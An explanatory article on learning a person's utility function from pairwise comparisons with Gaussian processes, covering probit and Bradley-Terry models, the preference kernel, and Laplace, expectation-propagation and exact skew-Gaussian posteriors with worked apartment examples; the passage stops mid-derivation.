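# Learning a person's utility function from pairwise comparisons with Gaussian processes, and the problem of unknown human values

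## What does it mean to learn a utility function from comparisons?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's past preferences to predict future ones. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees options a and b and chooses one. Many methods learn to predict directly which of two options the person will prefer. Others assume that each option has a hidden number, its utility, which is higher for options the person likes more, and try to infer these numbers from the choices. Gaussian process models, used in this field since 2005, estimate both the utilities and the uncertainty in each one.

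The practical need predates these models. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a system that must make decisions for a user, for instance in a clinic. The system has good estimates of what each decision would lead to, but little information about how much this user would mind each result. It could ask her for numbers, and the textbook way to do so is the standard gamble. She chooses between getting outcome x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst one otherwise. The utility of x, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the value of l at which she is indifferent between the two.

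People find such numbers hard to give. Urszula Chajewska and Daphne Koller, in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), used a database on prenatal testing in which each outcome combined the type of test, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage and the chance of a later pregnancy. There were 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. Interviewers could cover about ten outcomes an hour, so eliciting one patient's complete utility function would have taken more than six hours, and practitioners reported that inconsistent answers rose sharply after the first few questions. Choosing between two options is easier. The statistician Ralph Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), came to such comparisons through taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire quickly if they must judge many samples at once.

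### Preferences, utilities and gambles

Someone looking for an apartment has seen three. A and C are small flats in the city centre, and B is a larger place on the outskirts. Her preference relation describes which apartments she likes at least as much as which others. The relation is complete if she can rank every pair (ties allowed). It is transitive if, whenever she likes a at least as much as b and b at least as much as c, she also likes a at least as much as c. A utility function f represents the relation if f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when she likes a at least as much as b.

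*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function requires only that preferences be complete and transitive. We can construct one by giving each apartment a score equal to the number of apartments, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If she ranks A first, C second and B third, then A scores 3, C scores 2 and B scores 1. Transitivity guarantees that a better apartment never scores lower than a worse one, because it is at least as good as every apartment the worse one matches or beats. Infinite sets need further mathematical conditions, and real people's preferences are sometimes not transitive.

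It also provides very little. The scores 100, 2 and 1 represent her ranking just as well as 3, 2 and 1, and so does any other set of numbers in the same order. Economists call such a utility ordinal, meaning that only the order of the scores has meaning. Her ranking of the three apartments therefore can't determine whether she should take C for certain or toss a coin between A and B. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss averages 2, the same as C, but with scores of 100, 2 and 1 it averages 50.5, so she should toss.

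John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a different theorem, for a person who ranks gambles as well as plain options. It keeps completeness and transitivity and adds two axioms. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to C and C to B, some gamble between A and B is exactly as good to her as C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If she satisfies all four axioms, she ranks gambles by their expected utility, and her utility function is unique except for the choice of origin and scale, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Such a utility function is called cardinal, and ratios of differences in utility are meaningful.

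The literature sometimes conflates the two theorems. Abbasnejad (2017), in *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, lists the four axioms correctly, then a chapter later cites them as the reason users who compare plain items have utilities for those items. The conclusion is correct, but it already follows from the simpler theorem. Continuity and independence apply only to preferences between gambles, and citing them can mislead readers into thinking that comparing plain items produces a scale fit for weighing risks.

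### Why the same person gives different answers

So far the apartment hunter has been consistent, but a real one who compares A and C on Monday and again on Friday may well switch. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this kind of inconsistency to build a measurement scale. He supposed that the same specimen, such as a handwriting sample, seems a little better to an observer on some occasions and a little worse on others. He spaced his scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution around a typical value. In each comparison, the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

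In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, all impressions have the same standard deviation σ and vary independently. The difference between two of them then has standard deviation √2σ, which accounts for the factor 1.4142 in his equation. Write s for this standard deviation of the comparison noise, and the probability of a choice becomes

P(a chosen over b) = Φ((f(a) − f(b))/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the probit likelihood. With s = 1, a utility difference of 1 gives Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so she picks the better option 84% of the time. As s shrinks towards zero the formula turns back into the noise-free rule that the higher utility always wins, as Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) point out in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*.

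Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a close relative in 1952. They gave each option a positive worth π and set the probability of choosing a over b to π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)). If f is the logarithm of π, this equals 1/(1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b)))), the logistic function of the utility difference. Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess players in 1929, and others have rediscovered it since. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) adds a derivation in which, under plausible constraints, it comes out as the simplest model of its kind. The choice between the two formulas matters less than it might seem:

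| Utility difference | Probit, s = 1 | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry, difference × 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 70% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 85% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95% | 99.4% |

Most of the gap between the two curves comes from a difference in units. After the rescaling in the last column, they differ by at most about one percentage point. Bradley also reported very similar results in applications.

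Such a model can estimate the result of a comparison that nobody made. In a taste test that Bradley analysed, tasters compared four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the other pairs tested had 54 to 63 comparisons each. The fitted worths for versions 1 to 4 were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the estimated chance of someone choosing version 3 over version 4 was 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143), or about 62%. The model gives each version a single worth, so comparisons with versions 1 and 2 were enough to place 3 and 4 relative to each other. A test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model, but it could not check this prediction.

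The noise also gives the size of the gaps between utilities a meaning that a consistent ranking could not. If the apartment hunter chooses A over B 84% of the time and C over B 69% of the time, the probit puts A one unit above B and C half a unit above B, where a unit is one standard deviation of comparison error. Stretching the top of the scale would now change the predicted frequencies. This scale may not match the one her choices among gambles would reveal, because how reliably she picks A over B doesn't determine how much risk she would take to get A.

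The minority answers can be interpreted in different ways. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a person who chooses the option with lower utility as making an erroneous statement, either because the two options were too close to tell apart or because something disturbed her judgment. They separately discuss a person with two utilities, who might prefer one room temperature for exercise and another for relaxing. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another of his papers from 1927, Thurstone held that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments", not of correct ones. His reading seems safer for values, since nobody has an independent record of which apartment is better for her. He also wrote that pooling many people's judgments into one normal distribution is safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

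### Utility as a random variable

Bradley's worths are single best estimates. A system that has to decide after a handful of answers also needs to know how far off such estimates might be, and one way to find out is to treat the utility function as a random quantity. The system starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

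P(f | comparisons) ∝ P(comparisons | f) × P(f).

The left side is the posterior. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, here a product of probit terms, one for each answer.

Suppose, for simplicity, that f(A) − f(B) can only be +1 or −1, each with prior probability one half, and that s = 1. If she chooses A, the posterior probability of +1 is 84%. If she chooses A again, it rises to 0.84²/(0.84² + 0.16²), or about 97%. If she then chooses B, it falls back to 84%. The contrary answer weakens the conclusion without overturning it, as it should, since people sometimes make mistakes.

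Chajewska and Koller based their prior on a database of earlier patients' utilities, so a new patient needed to answer fewer questions. They assumed that a population consists of several types, that each person's utility function is a sum of smaller functions of a few attributes, and that the coefficients of that sum follow a Gaussian distribution within each type. Boutilier dealt with one user at a time. His system kept a probability density over all the ways to assign numbers between 0 and 1 to a list of outcomes. It updated the density after each yes-or-no answer to a standard gamble, allowing for mistaken answers, and judged a decision by its expected utility averaged over that density. He also ran into the problem that a yes-or-no answer cuts a Gaussian into two truncated pieces with different weights, and the next answer can cut each piece again, so t answers can leave 2^t pieces, or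 1,024 after ten answers.

Both methods describe a utility function with a fixed list of numbers, either one per outcome or one per coefficient. This works well for a clinic with 66 outcomes but less well for apartments, because new ones come on the market every week and the system has to estimate their utility too.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A multivariate Gaussian extends the bell curve to several quantities at once. It has a mean for each quantity and a covariance for each pair, the covariance being large when the two tend to be high or low together. A Gaussian process (GP) extends this to a whole function: it is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A preference model uses it as the prior for f. The mean is usually zero everywhere, so the content of the prior lies in the kernel k, a formula that takes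 the descriptions of two options and returns the prior covariance of their utilities. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance.

Suppose the descriptions cover size, rent and location, and that A and C lie 0.67 lengthscales apart while B lies 1.8 lengthscales from each of them. The kernel then gives this covariance matrix:

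| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **C** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Before any answers, each apartment has expected utility 0 with standard deviation 1, so none is the favourite. But the difference f(A) − f(C) has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, against 1.6 for f(A) − f(B), so the two central apartments are likely to be closer in utility. If we could learn that f(A) is exactly 1, the expected utility of C would rise to 0.8 and its standard deviation would drop to 0.6. For B, the expected utility would rise only to 0.2 and the standard deviation would drop only to 0.98. Learning the utility of one apartment shifts the expected utilities of the others in proportion to their covariance with it. The same would apply to a fourth apartment, since the kernel needs only its description.

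The numbers can mislead if the description omits something she cares about. For example, if balconies matter most to her and the listing leaves them out, A and C may be much less alike to her than 0.8 suggests.

Benavoli and Azzimonti credit the computer scientists Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani with first applying GPs to preferences, in 2005. Such models are nonparametric, meaning that f isn't restricted to a shape set by a fixed list of coefficients and can grow more complicated as answers come in. The tutorial's running example is a simulated person, Alice, whose utility for room temperature has three peaks. After 19 consistent comparisons between temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, none of them involving 18, the posterior for f(20) − f(18) still lay on both sides of zero. After 40 comparisons it lay almost entirely above zero, although Alice had never compared 18 with 20. The example shows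 that an answer about one pair of temperatures can inform the estimate for another pair, and that the posterior stays wide where the answers so far provide little information. It is only weak evidence of accuracy on real people, because Benavoli and Azzimonti drew Alice's utility curve and set the lengthscale themselves.

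## How does a Gaussian process turn comparisons into a utility function?

*Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) put a Gaussian process prior on a person's utility function and used Thurstone's noise model to connect that function to her answers. Researchers still use this combination. For example, *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the same likelihood in its search for a person's favourite option.

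The data consist of n options, each described by a list of numbers, and m comparisons between them. Most earlier methods turned every comparison into a training example for a classifier, so the size of the problem grew with m. Chu and Ghahramani instead treated the options' utilities as the unknowns. Fifty apartments give fifty unknowns, whether the apartment hunter has answered 60 questions or all 1,225 possible ones.

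### From answers to a posterior

The prior gives the n utilities mean zero and an n × n covariance matrix Σ. Its entries come from the same squared exponential kernel as before, which Chu and Ghahramani write as exp(−κd²/2). Their κ equals 1/ℓ², so the covariance fades over a short distance when κ is large.

Each answer has the probit likelihood, with a fresh Gaussian error on both utilities in every comparison, as in Thurstone's simplest case. For a whole set of answers, the model multiplies the probabilities:

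P(comparisons | f) = Φ(z₁) × Φ(z₂) × … × Φ(z_m),

where z is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one, divided by s. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior to give the posterior over the n utilities.

To see what the posterior favours, it helps to look for its highest point, the most probable set of utilities. This is the f that minimises

−ln Φ(z₁) − … − ln Φ(z_m) + ½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f.

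The logarithms penalize utilities that make her answers improbable. The last term penalizes extreme utilities and very different utilities for apartments with similar descriptions. Chu and Ghahramani proved that the whole expression is convex, so an algorithm that lowers it step by step can't get stuck in a local minimum above the global one.

At the minimum, the utility of any apartment a is a weighted sum of its covariances with the apartments she compared:

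f(a) = β₁k(a, x₁) + … + βₙk(a, xₙ).

Each answer adds φ(z)/(sΦ(z)) to the weight β of the chosen apartment and subtracts the same amount from the weight of the rejected one, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With s = 1, this amount is 0.80 when the two utilities are equal, 0.06 when the chosen apartment is already two units ahead, and 2.37 when it is two units behind. Surprising answers therefore change the estimated utilities much more than expected ones do. The sum also gives a utility for an apartment that has never appeared in a comparison.

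The posterior's highest point gives a single estimate of the utilities, without the uncertainty around it. The exact posterior is not Gaussian because the factors Φ(z) skew it, so Chu and Ghahramani approximated it with a Gaussian centred on that point, which loses some accuracy.

### Predicting a comparison nobody made

Take any two options a and b, compared or not. The posterior gives them expected utilities μ(a) and μ(b), and it gives their difference a variance V, equal to the variance of f(a) plus the variance of f(b) minus twice their covariance. The prediction rule of Chu and Ghahramani is

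P(a chosen over b | comparisons) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(s² + V)).

In the denominator, s² accounts for errors she may make in the comparison, and V accounts for possible errors in the model's utility estimates. Suppose that s = 1 and the estimated utility of a is one unit higher than that of the other option. If the utilities were known exactly, V would be 0 and the prediction would be Φ(1), or 84%. With V = 3, it falls to Φ(0.5), or 69%. More answers can shrink V but not s², so the prediction for a close pair stays near 50% even with many more answers.

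### One answer about three apartments

Apartments A, B and C again have prior variances of 1 and k(A, C) = 0.8, but the small covariances with B are now zero to simplify the arithmetic. The apartment hunter has answered one question, choosing A over B, and s = 1.

Before she answers, the difference g = f(A) − f(B) has mean 0 and variance 2. Her choice depends on g plus the comparison error, which has variance 1, so the total has variance 3. She chose A, so the total was positive. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 3 has an average of √3 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.382 when it is positive. Two thirds of the variance comes from g and one third from the error, so the posterior mean of g is two thirds of that average, or about 0.921.

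A and B have the same prior, so the 0.921 difference splits evenly between them. The expected utility of A rises to 0.461 and that of B falls to −0.461. The expected utility of C also rises, to 0.8 × 0.461 = 0.369, because its covariance with A is 0.8.

With a single answer, we can also calculate exact probabilities for the next comparison. If two zero-mean normal variables have correlation ρ, the chance that both are positive is

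1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

The literature usually calls this Sheppard's theorem, although *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) credits an earlier proposal by Stieltjes. Here one variable is the total behind the answer she gave, and the other is the total behind the next answer. If she compares A and B again, the two totals share g and have fresh errors, so their covariance is 2, their variances are 3 and ρ = 2/3. The chance that she chooses A both times is 1/4 + arcsin(2/3)/(2π). Dividing by 1/2, the prior chance of the first answer, gives

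P(A over B again) = 1/2 + arcsin(2/3)/π = 0.732.

For C against B, the covariance is between f(A) − f(B) and f(C) − f(B). It has a contribution of 0.8 from the similarity of A and C, and a contribution of 1 from B, which appears in both differences. So ρ = 1.8/3 = 0.6, and

P(C over B) = 1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π = 0.705.

One answer about A and B has moved the prediction for C, which she has never compared with anything, from 50% to 70.5%. Part of this shift has nothing to do with C. Her answer made B look worse, and that helps any rival of B. A fourth apartment D, with zero covariance with the other three, shows how much:

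| Next comparison | Expected difference in utility | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.921 | 73.2% |
| C against B | 0.829 | 70.5% |
| D against B | 0.461 | 60.8% |
| C against D | 0.369 | 58.6% |
| A against C | 0.092 | 53.1% |

D has a 60.8% chance of being chosen over B only because B's estimated utility has dropped. The rest of C's advantage over B comes from the kernel, which raises C's estimated utility because its description resembles A's. This effect alone makes C the favourite over D, since neither apartment appeared in her answer. If the covariances with B were 0.2 instead of zero, she would choose A over B again with probability 71% and C over B with probability 68%.

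After the answer, g has a variance of 1.151, so the prediction rule gives Φ(0.921/√2.151), or 73.5%, which is close to the exact 73.2%. The two differ slightly because the rule treats the posterior as Gaussian.

The well-known paper *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, by Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, misprints this rule. It leaves out the square root and puts minus signs in front of the noise variance and one of the utility variances. In this example, the misprinted formula gives a negative denominator and a 26% chance that she again chooses the apartment she has just chosen. Leaving out only the root gives 67%, which is harder to spot as an error because it looks reasonable.

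All these figures, and the product of probabilities in the likelihood, assume fresh errors in every comparison. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that this conflicts with a literal reading of the model, in which the error belongs to an option. If a bad photograph makes A look worse than it is, it will do so in every comparison, and asking about the same pair again will produce the same answer without adding information. In their test, each of 16 room temperatures got one fixed disturbance, and the simulated resident Alice then made 80 comparisons, never repeating a pair. The product likelihood fitted the disturbances as if they were part of her utility function and reported too little uncertainty. A version that estimated one lasting error per temperature avoided both faults. The two versions agree when each option appears in only one comparison, so the problem grows as the same options appear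 in more comparisons.

### The preference kernel

The calculation for C used covariances between differences of utilities, and the utilities themselves hardly mattered. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues turned this into a general method. They define g(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) and choose the units of utility so that s = 1. The probability that she chooses a over b is then Φ(g(a, b)).

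This is the formula of a standard probit classifier, which takes an object and returns the probability of a "yes". The object here is an ordered pair of apartments, and "yes" means that she chooses the first. To use a Gaussian process classifier, we need a prior for g. Subtraction turns jointly Gaussian variables into jointly Gaussian variables, so the prior on f already implies one. Its mean is zero, and its covariance follows by multiplying out the two differences:

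Cov(f(a) − f(b), f(c) − f(d)) = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d).

*Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning*, published the following year by Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, calls this the preference kernel. The kernel takes two pairs of options and measures how closely her preference in one pair is related to her preference in the other. For the pairs (A, B) and (C, B) it gives 0.8 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.8, the number that produced the 70.5%.

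The change of view simplifies the work without changing the predictions. Each answer now depends on one unknown number instead of two, and programmers can apply existing methods and software for Gaussian process classification to preferences. Houlsby and colleagues used this simpler likelihood to build a model of many users at once. The drawback is that the covariance matrix now has a row for each pair of options instead of each option. If the apartment hunter compares every pair of 50 apartments, the matrix has about 1.5 million entries instead of 2,500.

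The kernel also keeps the predictions consistent. The covariance between g(a, b) and g(b, a) is minus the variance of either, so one is always the negative of the other, and the probabilities of a over b and b over a add up to 1. Similarly, g(a, c) always equals g(a, b) + g(b, c). If g(a, b) and g(b, c) are both positive, g(a, c) is too, so no function drawn from this prior can put a above b, b above c and c above a. Her recorded answers may still form such a cycle, which the model treats as error.

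An ordinary classifier that receives the two descriptions side by side has to learn these rules from examples. Benavoli and Azzimonti compared the models on a version of Alice who cares about both temperature and humidity. They trained each model on 130 of her comparisons, tested it on 60 others and repeated this 50 times with new random pairs. The model with the preference kernel predicted 95% of the test answers correctly. A Gaussian process classifier with a standard kernel predicted 86% correctly and a small neural network 85%, although both were also trained on every pair in reverse order. When two training answers implied a third, the preference model always predicted the third correctly, and the other two did so 94% of the time. Alice was built to have a utility function, so the test favoured the model that assumes one.

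Someone who doubts that assumption can choose another kernel. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe one, k(a, c)k(b, d) − k(a, d)k(b, c), which still makes g(a, b) the negative of g(b, a) but allows cyclic preferences. They argue against using it by default because they think it is more accurate and informative to model what makes a person look irrational, such as noise or several conflicting utilities, than to assume that she is irrational.

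### Setting the kernel from the answers

The worked example assumed k(A, C) = 0.8 and s = 1. In practice, we have to choose κ and σ. Chu and Ghahramani choose the values with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of all the answers averaged over every utility function the prior allows.

A single answer, such as her choice of A over B, doesn't help us choose a kernel, because each outcome had probability one half under any kernel. Now suppose she also chooses C over B. The probability of both answers together is 0.352 if k(A, C) = 0.8 and 0.304 if k(A, C) = 0, so the pair mildly supports a kernel under which A and C are alike. If she had chosen B over C instead, the probabilities would be 0.148 and 0.196, which would mildly support k(A, C) = 0. With hundreds of answers, such small differences multiply into clear evidence for some kernels over others.

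The same method can determine which features of the options matter. A kernel with a single κ measures distance across all features at once, so a difference of one unit in floor number counts as much as a difference of one unit in rent. Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which Chu and Ghahramani took over from work on neural networks, gives each feature its own κ:

k(a, b) = exp(−½[κ₁(a₁ − b₁)² + … + κ_d(a_d − b_d)²]).

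Suppose two flats differ only in floor number, by two units. If κ for floor number is 1, the covariance of their utilities is exp(−2), about 0.14, and an answer about one flat reveals little about the other. If κ is 0.01, the covariance is 0.98, and the model treats the flats as almost the same. A κ near zero effectively removes the feature, so irrelevant details in a listing no longer make two flats look different.

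A large κ means that utility changes quickly as the feature changes. It doesn't show whether she wants more or less of the feature, and κ can be fairly small even when her utility rises steadily with extra space over a wide range. Still, Houlsby and colleagues mention that a researcher may want to learn the ARD weights themselves, with the utility function only as a means of doing so.

Each extra weight is another number to learn, so ARD can also hurt when answers are scarce. Bonilla and colleagues tested ARD on real people's preferences, using rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people in Japan. They learned the weights from a small sample of earlier users, then measured how good a sushi the system could recommend to a new user after a few questions. The recommendations were significantly better with the learned weights than with default ones. The weights covered features of the people,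 such as age and region, as well as features of the sushi, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sushi features alone.

### How accurate the predictions were

Chu and Ghahramani tested their model on five standard data sets from regression, the task of predicting a number from a list of features. They drew random pairs of items and used the known numbers to label one item in each pair as preferred. For the Boston housing data, for instance, they used house values. They trained the model on 100 to 1,000 of these comparisons, tested it on 20,000 more and repeated the procedure 20 times. They compared it with a support vector machine, a type of classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, trained on the same comparisons with the same kind of kernel. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

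| Data set | Training comparisons | Features | Support vector method | GP, one κ | GP with ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.01% | 14.43% | 16.56% |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.37% | 17.78% | 18.26% |
| MachineCpu | 500 | 6 | 15.31% | 12.12% | 12.86% |
| Boston housing | 700 | 13 | 13.30% | 12.85% | 10.44% |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.76% | 17.29% | 17.35% |

The Gaussian process with a single κ had the lower average error on all five data sets. The difference was statistically significant on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone, where it ranged from about 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points. ARD clearly reduced the error on the Boston data. On the other four sets, its average error was slightly higher than with a single κ, and the gap was largest on Pyrimidines, where the program had to learn 27 weights from 100 comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani call those four results comparable,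 which seems fair given the spread between repetitions.

A computer derived these preferences from a column of numbers, not from people's answers, so they never formed a cycle or changed from one day to the next. The results show that the method can recover an ordering from features and a modest number of comparisons, but not how well it works for people who hesitate or who care about things the features leave out.

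Two further tests in the same paper came a little closer to human judgment. In the first, experts had graded 201 documents, one at a time, as definitely, possibly or not relevant to a query, and each pair with different grades became a comparison. The two methods did about equally well. In the second, a simulated agent ranked up to ten actions by expected utility, given the probabilities of ten possible states of the world. The program was trained on 50 of these rankings and tested on how well it predicted new ones. Each action needed its own Gaussian process because the features described the situation, not the actions. The Gaussian process method was clearly better in this test, especially when there were many actions.

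*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) fitted a separate Gaussian process to each participant's choices between vibration signals. Within 40 rounds of questions, the models correctly predicted 92.3% of held-out comparisons on average, with a range from 85% to 100%. The participants' confidence averaged 4.38 out of 5, so many of these pairs may have been easy to decide, and closer pairs would probably have lowered the accuracy. Participants also tuned a signal by hand until they considered it the best. On average, this signal ranked at about the 81st percentile of their learned utility function, which suggests the models were better at telling good signals from bad ones than at identifying the best one.

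## How accurate is the computed posterior, and what does it cost?

The prediction rule in the last section was almost exact for the apartment hunter's single answer, but it used the true mean and variance of g = f(A) − f(B). These are easy to calculate after one answer but hard after fifty, so a program has to approximate them.

The difficulty comes from the probit likelihood, which makes the posterior non-Gaussian. A distribution is Gaussian when the logarithm of its density is quadratic, as the prior's is. If the apartment hunter could report g itself with Gaussian error, each report would add another quadratic term and the posterior would stay Gaussian. Her choice instead adds ln Φ(g), which falls roughly like −g²/2 when g is very negative and is almost flat when g is large and positive. The posterior therefore drops steeply on the negative side and keeps nearly the prior's shape on the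 positive side. Choosing A over B makes it very unlikely that A is far worse, but hardly helps to distinguish an A that is three units better from one that is ten.

### Laplace's approximation

Chu and Ghahramani used Laplace's approximation, which has two steps. The first finds the posterior's highest point by minimising the convex expression from the last section. After one answer, with s = 1 and a prior variance of 2 for g, that expression is

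−ln Φ(g) + g²/4.

Its slope is zero where φ(g)/Φ(g) = g/2, which gives g = 0.765.

The second step measures how sharply the expression curves at that point, since a sharp curve means a narrow posterior. The second derivative is 0.439 from the answer plus 0.5 from the prior, or 0.939 in total. The fitted Gaussian has a variance of 1/0.939, or 1.065, and the prediction rule gives

P(A over B again) ≈ Φ(0.765/√(1 + 1.065)) = 0.703.

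Most of the error in Laplace's approximation comes from its mean, which is placed at the peak of the posterior. The exact posterior has a longer tail towards high values of g, so its mean is 0.921, well above the peak. The approximation's variance is also too small (the exact value is 1.151), but this partly offsets the error in the mean, because a smaller variance makes the prediction more confident.

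### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation (EP) replaces the factor Φ(z) for each comparison with a Gaussian-shaped factor, so that the product is Gaussian too. It then improves the factors one at a time:

1. Remove one comparison's factor from the current posterior.
2. Put the true Φ(z) in its place, and calculate the mean and variance of the result.
3. Choose a new Gaussian factor that gives the posterior this same mean and variance.
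4. Move on to the next comparison, and keep going round until the factors stop changing.

With one answer there is only one factor, so a single round gives the exact mean and variance. The factor acts like a noisy measurement of g, with a reading of 2.17 and an error variance of 2.71. The prediction is 0.735, the same as the rule gave before, and the only remaining error comes from the shape of the curve. With more answers, the mean and variance are no longer exact, because the rest of the posterior in step 1 is itself approximate. The factors also don't always converge, and Simpson and Gurevych (2019) note in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* that EP is not guaranteed to do so.

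Judging by this example, one might not bother with anything better than EP, or even Laplace. But the example has a lot of noise relative to the spread of the utilities. Suppose that each apartment's utility has a prior variance of 50 instead of 1, while s stays at 1 and A and B remain uncorrelated:

| Prior variance | Method | Mean of g | Variance of g | A over B again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.921 | 1.151 | 73.2% |
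| 1 | EP | 0.921 | 1.151 | 73.5% |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.765 | 1.065 | 70.3% |
| 50 | Exact | 7.94 | 37.0 | 95.5% |
| 50 | EP | 7.94 | 37.0 | 90.1% |
| 50 | Laplace | 2.38 | 14.9 | 72.5% |

Laplace's approximation is now very inaccurate. The likelihood is so flat beyond about 2.4 that the prior pulls the posterior's peak back, although most of the plausible values of g are much higher. EP has the right mean and variance, but its prediction is still too low because its bell curve puts almost 10% of its weight below zero, compared with about 3% for the exact posterior.

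### The exact posterior is skewed

The exact posterior after any number of comparisons has a formula. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021) proved in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* that this posterior is a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows lopsided distributions.

The proof extends the reasoning behind the single-answer example, where her choice showed that the utility difference plus the comparison error was positive. With m answers, m such totals are all positive. Before the answers, the totals and the utilities are jointly Gaussian. The posterior is therefore what remains of a Gaussian when we keep only the cases in which m related Gaussian variables are positive. Statisticians call the result a unified skew-normal distribution. With s = 1, its density is

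p(f | comparisons) = N(f; 0, Σ) × Φ_m(Wf) / Φ_m(0; WΣWᵀ + I).

The matrix W has one row per comparison, with 1 for the chosen option, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The first factor is the prior, and Φ_m(Wf) is the product of probit terms. The denominator, the marginal likelihood, is the prior probability that all m totals are positive.

The formula alone doesn't give a mean or a credible interval, so a program estimates them from random samples. For each sample, it first draws the m totals from their joint Gaussian, restricted to positive values, and then draws the utilities from their Gaussian given those totals.

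Drawing the totals is the hard part. The simplest way is to draw from the unrestricted Gaussian and discard every draw that contains a negative total. But if 45 comparisons involved 45 separate pairs of unrelated options, we would keep only one draw in 35 trillion. Benavoli and colleagues instead use linear elliptical slice sampling. It starts from a set of totals that meets all the conditions, draws a second set at random and traces an ellipse through both. It then calculates which parts of the ellipse meet the conditions and picks its next set of totals from those parts, so it discards no draws.

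Benavoli and Azzimonti cite Takeno and colleagues (2023) for the finding that such sampling is more accurate than Laplace's approximation, expectation propagation or a variational approximation. Benavoli and Azzimonti use it for the probit model in their 2026 tutorial. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) derives an exact version of one rule for choosing questions, but leaves skew Gaussian processes to future work.

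### What the approximations got wrong in tests

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, compared all three methods on a simulated utility function with several peaks, cos(5x) + exp(−x²/2). They picked 25 random points between −2.6 and 2.6 and generated 45 error-free comparisons between them. Every method used the same kernel, with lengthscale 0.33 and prior variance 50, so any disagreement came from how each method computed the posterior.

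Neither approximation matched the exact posterior of f(x) − f(0.05), where 0.05 was the best of the 25 points. That posterior was strongly skewed, which makes sense because comparisons can show that a point is worse than the best one without showing how much worse.

A second test combined direct measurements on one half of the range with 30 comparisons on the other. The three methods agreed on the half with measurements. On the other half, Laplace's approximation put the mean far too low and covered too narrow a range, while EP needed a large variance to cover the skewed posterior. Benavoli and colleagues conclude from such examples that Laplace tends to underestimate uncertainty and EP to overestimate it. The 2021 paper shows the same fault in Laplace's approximation after only seven comparisons, at x = 0.19.

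These cases are hard for a Gaussian approximation because the simulated answers contained no errors and the prior variance was 50, the setting that gave such poor results in the table above. If a person often changes her mind, the posterior will be less skewed, and EP may be good enough. Benavoli and colleagues also cite Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), who studied classifiers and recommended EP over the other Gaussian approximations unless its slightly longer running time was unacceptable.

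Errors in the uncertainty do more harm when a program uses that uncertainty to decide what to ask. In eight classification tasks, Benavoli and colleagues started with 10 labelled examples and let each method request 90 more labels. With Laplace's approximation, accuracy often failed to improve with more labels, and the program kept requesting labels for examples it had already seen. The exact posterior gave the best results on all eight tasks and clearly beat EP on six. It also beat both approximations at finding the best option on six standard test functions, with 100 comparisons per search. None of these experiments used people's preferences.

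### Fitting the kernel and the noise

Even a program that samples from the exact posterior first needs kernel and noise parameters, and choosing them usually still involves approximation. The marginal likelihood used to choose them is the probability that m correlated totals are all positive. The arcsine formula from the last section gives this probability for two totals, but larger m requires numerical methods, which Benavoli and colleagues consider practical up to a few hundred observations.

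Chu and Ghahramani estimate it from the Laplace approximation:

P(comparisons) ≈ exp(−S) × |I + ΣΛ|^(−1/2).

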